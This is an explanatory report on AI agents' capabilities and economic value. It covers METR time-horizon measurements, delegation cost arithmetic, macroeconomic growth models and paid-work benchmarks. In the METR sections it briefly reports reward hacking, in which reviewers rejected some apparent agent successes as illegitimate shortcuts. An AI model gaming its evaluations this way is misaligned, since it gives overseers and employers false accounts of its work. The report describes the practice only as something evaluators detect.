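# The economic prize of AI agents and the race among companies and governments to build them

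## What an AI agent is and what it would mean to solve agency

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command-line terminal or an email account. A person sets the task, such as fixing a program that crashes, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours with little supervision. Models and software built to work this way, rather than to answer single questions, are called agentic AI. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* defines agentic AI as AI that "can execute actions in order to accomplish goals". It notes that steam power, electricity and computers all eventually led to more employment and higher earnings, but that AI could be an exception if it came to "work as independently as humans do". Companies and governments are spending heavily on that possibility, because whoever sold such a system could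 compete for much of what the world now pays in wages.

### The agent loop

The core of an agent is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. A second program, called the scaffold, connects the model to its tools. The scaffold gives the model a description of the task and its current state, such as the files in the project and the last error message. The model outputs an action, such as running a test. The scaffold runs the test and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the run hits a limit on time or text.

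The same model can power either a chatbot or an agent. A person using a chatbot reads each answer, tries it out, and tells the model if, for example, the program still crashes. An agent's results go straight back to the model without anyone checking them between steps, so a mistake at step five becomes part of the input to step six.

### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose an agent attempts a task of 100 steps and has a 99% chance of getting each step right, regardless of the others. Its chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. For an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it is about 90%. The two agents would look almost identical on a test of single steps, but the first would usually fail at the long task and the second would usually succeed. The first agent's chance of success falls to about 50% at 69 steps, and the second's at 693. Under these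 assumptions, an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real agents can also correct their mistakes. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *r* is the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs, success depends on the rate of unrepaired errors, *e*(1 − *r*). An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten has an unrepaired error rate of 0.1%, which brings its success rate on the 100-step task back to about 90%. Error correction seems to explain a good part of how agents have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in what agents can do mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with logical reasoning and tool use.

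However, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites evidence that prompting a model to reconsider its answers can make it replace correct ones with wrong ones. If the agent above also turned one correct step in every 200 into an error while checking its work, its success rate on the 100-step task would fall from 90% to about 55%. The paper also describes experiments in which early errors raised the error rate at later steps in models that answered without reasoning first. The simple calculation overestimates these models' success rates because it assumes that errors are independent. By contrast, the Chinese model Qwen3, with its reasoning mode on, stayed relatively stable even at the hundredth turn.

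### The time horizon

Steps are a poor unit of measurement because one agent may do in a single step what takes another five. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, instead measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon, in METR's terms, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Kwa and colleagues, who work at METR, introduced the measure with a suite of about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite has since grown to 228, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, under roughly the same conditions as the agent, and takes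 the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers go through suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing score by some illegitimate shortcut. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

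where *t* is the human time for the task, *b* sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's May 2026 risk report put the time horizons of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80% success. If agents failed only through independent slips at a constant rate, the first figure would be about three times the second, whatever the rate. It is about eight times the second, so something else must also cause failures. METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, suggest that many failures come from particular tasks the model cannot do at all. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about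 a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again will not help with the tasks it cannot do.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. Doing many short tasks does not lengthen the horizon, because METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

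### From minutes to a working week

The first widely used agents appeared in the spring of 2023, when hobbyists' projects such as Auto-GPT put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop with a web browser and a file system. They drew much attention but mostly repeated steps without making progress. This is unsurprising in hindsight, given GPT-4's estimated time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* gives as 4 minutes.

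Progress after that was fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a horizon of about 55 minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes that spring, and GPT-5 about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. In November the best models were at about a working week, already around her 80th percentile. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that figure, citing The Information's coverage of METR's latest update, and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra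 among the models.

The pace has also picked up. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. Faisal gives the November figure as 3.6 months.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

It is unclear how far to trust the newest numbers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20, 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

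The most basic problem is that METR has too few tasks that the models fail. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Opus 4.6 failed so few that the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR added a warning that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put any upper bound on the model's abilities.

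METR responded in November by adding much longer tasks, but these are expensive to calibrate. Timing several experts on a week-long job costs weeks of professional wages, and some of them will fail, so the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend therefore deserves more confidence than any single horizon estimate, including "a working week".

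Longer tasks are also harder to score. According to Metavert's account of the May risk report, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored released runs from eight benchmarks and argues that much of the apparent saturation comes from pass/fail grading. In one re-run, models that tied on pass/fail differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity, which the tests had discarded. Finer grading would separate the top models better, but it would not supply the missing human times.

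Kinniment and colleagues also added a few tasks that no program can grade. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and staff judged the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Every model had been "clearly below the bar" on the design task a year earlier, but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was now "borderline above the bar". There are still too few tasks of this kind to draw a trend line for judgment like the one for software.

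### Two meanings of "solved"

People in the industry may mean either of two things by "solving agency". In the narrower sense, agency is solved when an agent reliably completes well-specified tasks, which have complete instructions, the materials at hand, and a clear test of success. In the broader sense, it is solved when an agent can replace a remote worker, someone who does a whole job through a computer.

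METR's suite mostly measures the first. Succeeding half the time on week-long tasks is remarkable, but it is far from reliable. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs a success rate closer to 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. The spring horizons were 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. The logistic formula that fits both gives a 99% horizon of about 44 seconds, while the earlier constant-error calculation, starting from the same 12 hours, gives about ten minutes. These extrapolations differ so widely that the published horizons are a poor guide to what agents can do at the level of reliability that unsupervised work requires.

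The second sense requires more than reliability. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. First, its human times are based on newcomers with no background in the project, and an experienced employee would need less time. Second, its tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Third, most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) had already noted that every task in the original suite could be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) works best on such tasks. If so, the suite favours the skills that are easiest to train.

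The sharpest challenge to METR's chart is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models do work assigned by their own staff. According to Faisal, Naam used these data to derive 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam gets those estimates by converting a general capability score into a METR horizon, which is debatable. He also addresses the objection that some of the assigned tasks may have been impossible.

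That last objection is stronger than it might seem. Suppose that 15% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, because the person left out a crucial fact or asked for something impossible. On the curve through METR's spring readings, the task length at which the overall success rate is 80% would then fall from an hour and a half to about 11 minutes. The 15% is invented for illustration, but a modest rate of failure at tasks of every length could produce much of Naam's gap without any special weakness at long ones. Employers would still have to deal with the failures, whatever their cause.

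The evidence so far suggests that agency has not been solved in the broader sense. METR judged in June that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. If agency were solved only in the narrower sense, agents would still find buyers. But someone would have to cut the job into well-specified pieces, supply the missing context and check the results, and the cost of that labour would reduce the savings.

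## How the value of an agent is estimated

The value of an agent starts with a single task. Suppose a person's work on the task costs an employer *H*. An attempt by the agent costs *c*, and someone then spends time worth *r* checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and when it fails, a person does the whole task at the usual cost. Delegating therefore costs *c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H* on average. Compared with giving the task to a person straight away, it saves

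*pH* − *c* − *r*

Suppose a task takes $400 of a professional's time (*H*), an agent's attempt costs $10 (*c*), and checking the result costs $50 (*r*). An agent that succeeds half the time saves an average of $140 per task, even though a person has to redo the other half. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time loses the employer an average of $20 per task. The break-even success rate is (*c* + *r*)/*H*, or 15%, so an agent can be worth using even if it fails at most tasks.

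The employer saves even more by knowing which tasks to hand over, because failures can cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-5's did in METR's tests. If an agent with a 50% success rate always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half, an employer who can tell them apart saves $340 on each task in the first half and nothing on the rest. The average saving is then $170 per task instead of $140.

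In this example the check costs five times as much as the agent, so halving the price of the model would add $5 to the saving, while halving the checking time would add $25. Checking also limits how much one person can get done. If checking a task takes an eighth of the time the task used to take, a professional can complete at most eight times as many tasks, even with a free and perfect agent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy and calls human verification the ultimate weak link, which would prevent runaway growth even if AI did 99% of the work. By the same arithmetic, though, a remaining 1% of human effort would still allow a hundredfold increase.

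### Errors that nobody notices

The calculation so far assumes that the check catches every failure. Suppose it misses a share *m* of the failed attempts, and each missed failure later costs *D*. The employer avoids the cost of redoing those tasks but pays for the damage, so the expected saving falls by (1 − *p*)*m*(*D* − *H*).

If the checker misses one failure in ten and a missed failure costs $4,000, the agent that succeeds half the time loses $40 per task instead of saving $140. The employer would still save money if a missed failure cost less than $3,200. People also make mistakes that go unnoticed, so a full comparison would count the cost of those too.

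An employer can use the same numbers to decide when to stop checking the agent's work. Without a check, the saving is *H* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*D*. At a 95% success rate, the employer saves $302 per task by checking every result and $190 by checking none. At 99%, the savings are $332 with checks and $350 without. The two are equal at about 98.5%. In this example, an agent provides most of its value well below that rate, but the employer needs the last few percentage points to take people out of the process altogether. Tests on real work can measure *p*. The other two quantities are harder to estimate because unnoticed errors are hard to count.

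### From one task to the wage bill

The simplest estimate for the whole economy is the total paid for computer work multiplied by the share that agents might capture. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses the conventional figure of 60% for labour's share of US income. That makes the American wage bill, including benefits, roughly $18 trillion. World GDP is around $120 trillion. If about half goes to labour, the world's wage bill is about $60 trillion.

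There is no official figure for how much labour income pays for work done on a computer. Korinek and colleagues count management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4% of American workers. At average pay, these workers would earn about $11 trillion a year in total. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that half of labour income, or a third of GDP, pays for work a remote worker could do, which gives about $10 trillion. The two estimates are close partly by luck, because the first has errors in opposite directions. It is too high because it includes nurses and schoolteachers, who do much of their work away from a screen, and too low because workers in cognitive occupations tend to earn more than average. The worldwide share is surely lower than the American one, because far more people elsewhere work in farming and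 other manual jobs. If it were half the American share, the world would be paying nearly $20 trillion a year for computer work.

A tenth of the American figure would be $1.1 trillion a year. Estimates like this, based on a share of wages, drive much of the excitement about agents, but they rest on several assumptions that are usually unstated.

The estimate assumes that customers would pay as much for an agent as for a person. At that price they would have no reason to switch, and competition among sellers could push the price much closer to the cost of running the model. The estimate also leaves out failures and the cost of checking the agent's work. In the example above, an agent that succeeds half the time saves only $140 of a $400 wage cost, and the customer is better off without it if the seller charges more than $150 per attempt.

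The estimate also treats the amount of work as fixed. If reviewing a contract became 90% cheaper, companies would probably have many more contracts reviewed, including some that nobody reads carefully today. The market would then be larger than the old wage bill suggests. But agents could also lower the wages of the people they compete with, which would reduce the spending that sellers hope to capture.

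When an agent replaces a worker, the employer saves the wages, but the economy as a whole gains only if the displaced worker goes on to produce something else or the savings pay for something that would not otherwise exist. The wage bill is a rough ceiling on what sellers of agents could charge for the work people do now. Estimating how much richer agents would make the world requires a model of economic growth.

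### Adding up the savings across tasks

The standard method resembles the delegation formula applied to every task at once. Economists measure an economy's efficiency by its total factor productivity (TFP), the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. A result known as Hulten's theorem gives the effect of a small improvement:

TFP gain ≈ share of spending on the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

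If tasks that make up 5% of all costs become 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 1%.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied this to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that about 20% of US tasks are exposed to AI and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He used an average saving of 27% of labour costs from experiments with early AI assistants, which is about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade. He lowered this to 0.53% because some of the tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success, which makes them harder for AI to learn.

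The arithmetic is sound, but its inputs describe the AI of 2023. If AI could help with 40% of tasks, companies found half of those worth automating, and doing so cut their total cost by 30%, the same calculation would give 6%, about nine times as much. Other economists have made smaller changes. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and estimates that GDP would rise by 1.5% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned several of Acemoglu's empirical choices and, according to Jones and Tonetti, estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year, compared with less than 0.1 in Acemoglu's estimate.

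Korinek and colleagues provide the most recent version of this calculation. They multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, how often people use AI for those tasks, and the productivity gain from each use. In their middle scenario for 2030, these are 30%, 40% and 57%. The formula converts the 57% gain to a logarithm, ln(1.57) ≈ 0.45, and multiplies the product by labour's 60% share of income: 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. The full model gives the results below, measured against an economy without AI.

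| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises by more than TFP mainly because higher returns attract investment. In the extreme scenario the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been.

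Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Their starting point for mid-2026 is close to the bottom of the range, with AI affecting 14% of tasks and people using it a tenth of the times those tasks come up. With those values, the formula implies that AI has so far raised American TFP by about 0.3%. The share of work done with AI would have to nearly triple by 2030 to reach even the modest scenario, and grow more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

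The extreme scenario also illustrates a flaw in the slice-of-wages estimate. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and because these occupations also employ fewer people, their total wage bill is 31% lower. The wage bill of all other occupations rises by nearly the same amount, because people who can do physical work become relatively scarce. Total labour income therefore hardly changes, and the whole gain in GDP goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises by 81%.

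### The case for explosive growth

The scenarios above stop in 2030 and leave out most of the ways AI could speed up its own spread. Economists who expect far larger effects think those feedbacks will come to dominate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% in a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. They see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth before 2100.

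The central argument is that labour is the one major input that investment cannot quickly expand. A profitable company can double its machines in a few years, but the population does not double with them, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them. An AI system that could fully substitute for a worker would remove that limit. Companies could then invest their profits in more AI workers as well as more machines, and the larger workforce would produce more output to invest.

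The pace of growth depends on the cost of a digital worker. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. Hardware that could match it cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. Their simplest model, which assumes no technological progress, then produces growth above 30% a year as long as the economy invests at least a fifth of its output, as many rich countries do. If the brain needs ten times as much computation, which the same source considers possible, a digital worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows well. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence that the price of a given amount of computation halves about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in less than a decade.

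A second version of the argument adds research. Unlike most other inputs, new ideas can be used by any number of people at once. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and land, its output should roughly double, and if it also has better ideas, output should more than double. Ideas get harder to find, and on the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. In their model, that is still enough for growth to keep accelerating, even if doubling every physical input raised output by only 61%.

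Epoch AI, where both of them worked, later built these feedbacks into a simulation that anyone can run online, described in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys chips and research, which together determine how much effective computation is available. More computation lets AI do a larger share of tasks, with more copies working on each. That raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. The model also includes forces that slow the loop, such as the cost of building capacity quickly, limits on energy, and tasks where productivity lags.

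Some of the model's simplifications tend to make growth faster. A benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions, with perfect foresight unless the user turns on the uncertainty option, and a shortage of training data never holds AI back. Others tend to make growth slower, such as leaving out all productivity growth that does not come from AI. The model is most useful for tracing which assumptions lead to which outcomes.

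### The bottleneck reply

Sceptics point out that earlier major technologies did not change the growth rate. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, gives computing as an example. An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

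Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) gave the standard explanation. Production needs many different tasks, and when machines make some of them cheap, the economy spends a growing share of its time and money on the rest. The tasks that are hard to improve, which economists call weak links, then limit how fast the economy grows. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

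Jones and Tonetti turn this into a formula. It uses the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks have to come in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of another. Now let AI perform, in unlimited quantities, all the tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP. If σ is below one, output rises by a factor of

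(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. At that value, unlimited free cognitive work of every kind, including any job done remotely, would raise GDP by only 18 or 19%, even though cognitive work makes up a third of GDP.

They also simulate the coming decades, with AI automating research as well as production. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If the whole economy instead starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower scenario, whether machines will eventually do every task or only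 97% of them makes almost no difference to growth for 75 years, so growth statistics would be a poor way to tell which will happen.

These simulations rest on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past, a step they call heroic. They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points a year. They describe the draft as preliminary, and its numbers have already changed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), written less than three weeks before the current version, quotes the paper as predicting that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

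### What divides the two sides

The two camps differ over the formula as well as σ. Erdil and Besiroglu say that σ would have to be below about a third to block massive increases in output, and Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is just under that. When AI takes over some tasks, Jones and Tonetti hold the labour and capital devoted to all the other tasks fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu let the freed workers and machines move to the tasks that AI cannot do, where the economy now needs them most. This multiplies the gain by a further 1/(1 − *s*). The table applies both formulas to the same cases.

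| Share of the economy automated | σ | Output if freed workers and machines do not move | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

Even at Jones and Tonetti's low value of σ, unlimited cognitive work adds 78% to GDP if everyone who used to do it finds equally productive work elsewhere. This movement of workers also helps explain an apparent contradiction between two papers that Charles Jones co-wrote in the same year. In one, infinitely productive AI does all cognitive work, and GDP rises by less than a fifth. In the extreme scenario of the other, by Korinek and colleagues, AI does about half of cognitive work at a little over twice the productivity, and GDP rises by a third. The second paper lets workers move and capital grow,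 and it sets σ at 0.5.

A great deal of money therefore depends on how easily people can change occupations. Changing is hard, since a laid-off software engineer cannot immediately start work as an electrician. In the extreme scenario, this difficulty leaves 17.9% of cognitive workers unemployed in 2030. The right-hand column also assumes that AI's output is unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that if AI added at most nine times as much input to each task as people supply now, even full automation could raise output no more than tenfold. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million digital workers.

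A hundredfold increase in output counts as explosive growth only if it happens within about 17 years. Over a century, the same increase would mean growth of less than 5% a year.

The deepest disagreement is over whether some essential work will always need people. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth explodes if AI automates everything, including research, while Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks could prevent this if people keep enough of the tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if 5% of tasks always need a human, unlimited automation of the rest makes output only 3.6 times larger, and growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at that 5%. If the share needing a human keeps shrinking towards zero, the outcome depends on how fast. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which tasks are strongly complementary but production generates data that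 lets AI take on new ones, and growth still explodes in finite time. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result, provided that automation advances quickly enough.

For AI agents, this favours the cautious side, at least at first. An agent that could do everything a remote worker can do would still leave about two thirds of the economy to people and physical equipment. Such an agent could be enormously valuable without producing growth of 30% a year. Explosive growth would also require robots, or agents that speed up research so much that good robots soon follow. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds very little by 2030, but they leave out some important feedbacks between research and automation and regard their estimate as a lower bound.

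In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters about US economic growth. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5%, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%. When asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts still expected only about 4%. Most of their disagreement came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI would progress.

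### Government and consultancy forecasts

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, collects the main published estimates of AI's effect on the level of GDP. They run from about 1%, the low end of Acemoglu's range, to 45%, the top of a range from economists at the Bank for International Settlements. Goldman Sachs estimates 7% over ten years. For comparison, the Council cites an estimate that the whole information technology revolution raised US GDP by about 14%. The White House reprinted the list almost unchanged in April.

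AI investment added 1.3% to GDP at an annualised rate in the first half of 2025. The Council argues that this already seems to rule out the lowest estimates, but it does not, because Acemoglu's estimate is about productivity, and building a data centre counts towards GDP whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive. The Council notes in a footnote that the 1.3% comes before any productivity gains.

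The table also contains little on AI that can fully replace human labour, the case that matters most for the largest estimates of the prize. All but one of its studies assume that AI can replace human labour only partly. The exception is a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. The Council acknowledges that such AI would lead to "a very different world" but excludes it from its analysis.

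Two of the entries come from consultancies. McKinsey puts the long-run gain in world GDP at 2.4 to 4.1%, and PricewaterhouseCoopers puts it at 1 to 15% over ten years. Consultancies also forecast the size of the market for AI agents, and these forecasts deserve even less weight. They typically extend a recent growth rate for a decade, so a small change in the assumed rate changes the result severalfold. Their totals depend on which products the forecaster counts as agents, and they measure what customters might spend, which can differ widely from what customers or the economy would gain. The firms that publish them often sell advice on adopting AI, and they rarely disclose enough for others to repeat the calculation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, but its institute published the equations and parameters behind its scenarios, so a sceptic can rerun them with lower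 numbers.

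## Whether agents can do paid work: tests and labour-market evidence

An agent's value to an employer depends heavily on *p*, the chance that it succeeds at a task. Several groups have estimated *p* by giving agents real or realistic paid work. The best agents now match or beat professionals on most self-contained office tasks, but they complete only about a fifth of whole freelance projects well enough for a client to accept. Their effect on workplaces is harder to measure, and it barely shows up in the available studies of national employment.

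### Single tasks: GDPval

OpenAI built a test called GDPval to cover ordinary office work across the economy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 largely digital occupations whose American workers earn $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote from a price list. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

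Other experts in the same occupation grade the results by comparing the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and picking the better one or calling a tie. In the first round, on 220 of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its newer GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

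The headline number is less reliable than it looks, because the grading was noisy. Two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, and some could probably guess which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders also took appearance into account. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, which might matter more to a paying client.

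Even the first result was good enough to be useful. Graders took a little over an hour per comparison. If checking a seven-hour task takes an hour and the model costs almost nothing, the delegation formula gives an average saving of 2.3 hours per task at a success rate of 47.6%, and 4.2 hours at 74%. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that experts could save time and money by trying the model first and doing the work themselves if the result was unsatisfactory. But these calculations leave out the time spent writing the request. GDPval tasks include all the context the model needs, and models did worse when the researchers removed some of it.

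### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a test from 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects range across product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. On average they took a person 29 hours and cost $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

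The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and would be acceptable to a reasonable client. Three human evaluators vote on each project. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it tended to succeed on the cheaper ones. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables and missing pieces in 36%. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

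Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In October Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra second at 20.83%. On a test of 240 projects, those scores differ by one success, 51 against 50, which is very little evidence that either model is better.

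Better test conditions account for some of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their budget as $30 per project. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise their work. The models clearly improved as well. Opus 4.8 had nearly the same set-up as Fable 5, apart from a smaller budget, and scored about half as high.

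At these success rates, handing every project to an agent would probably lose money. With a 15.8% chance of success and an average project price of $633, the expected saving is $100 per project before costs. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project in the test, and a client would also have to check the result.

### Changes a maintainer would merge: FrontierCode

Most coding tests check only whether a program works. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on one of these, SWE-Bench Pro V2. But the maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes to merge into the code, reject many changes that work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a test based on maintainers' standards. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and specified what they would require before merging a change.

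Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new best score of 49.1%, for Fable 5.2. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and any other change earns a weighted share of the points. No change can score more than 100%, so if every task counts equally, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes must have met all the essential requirements.

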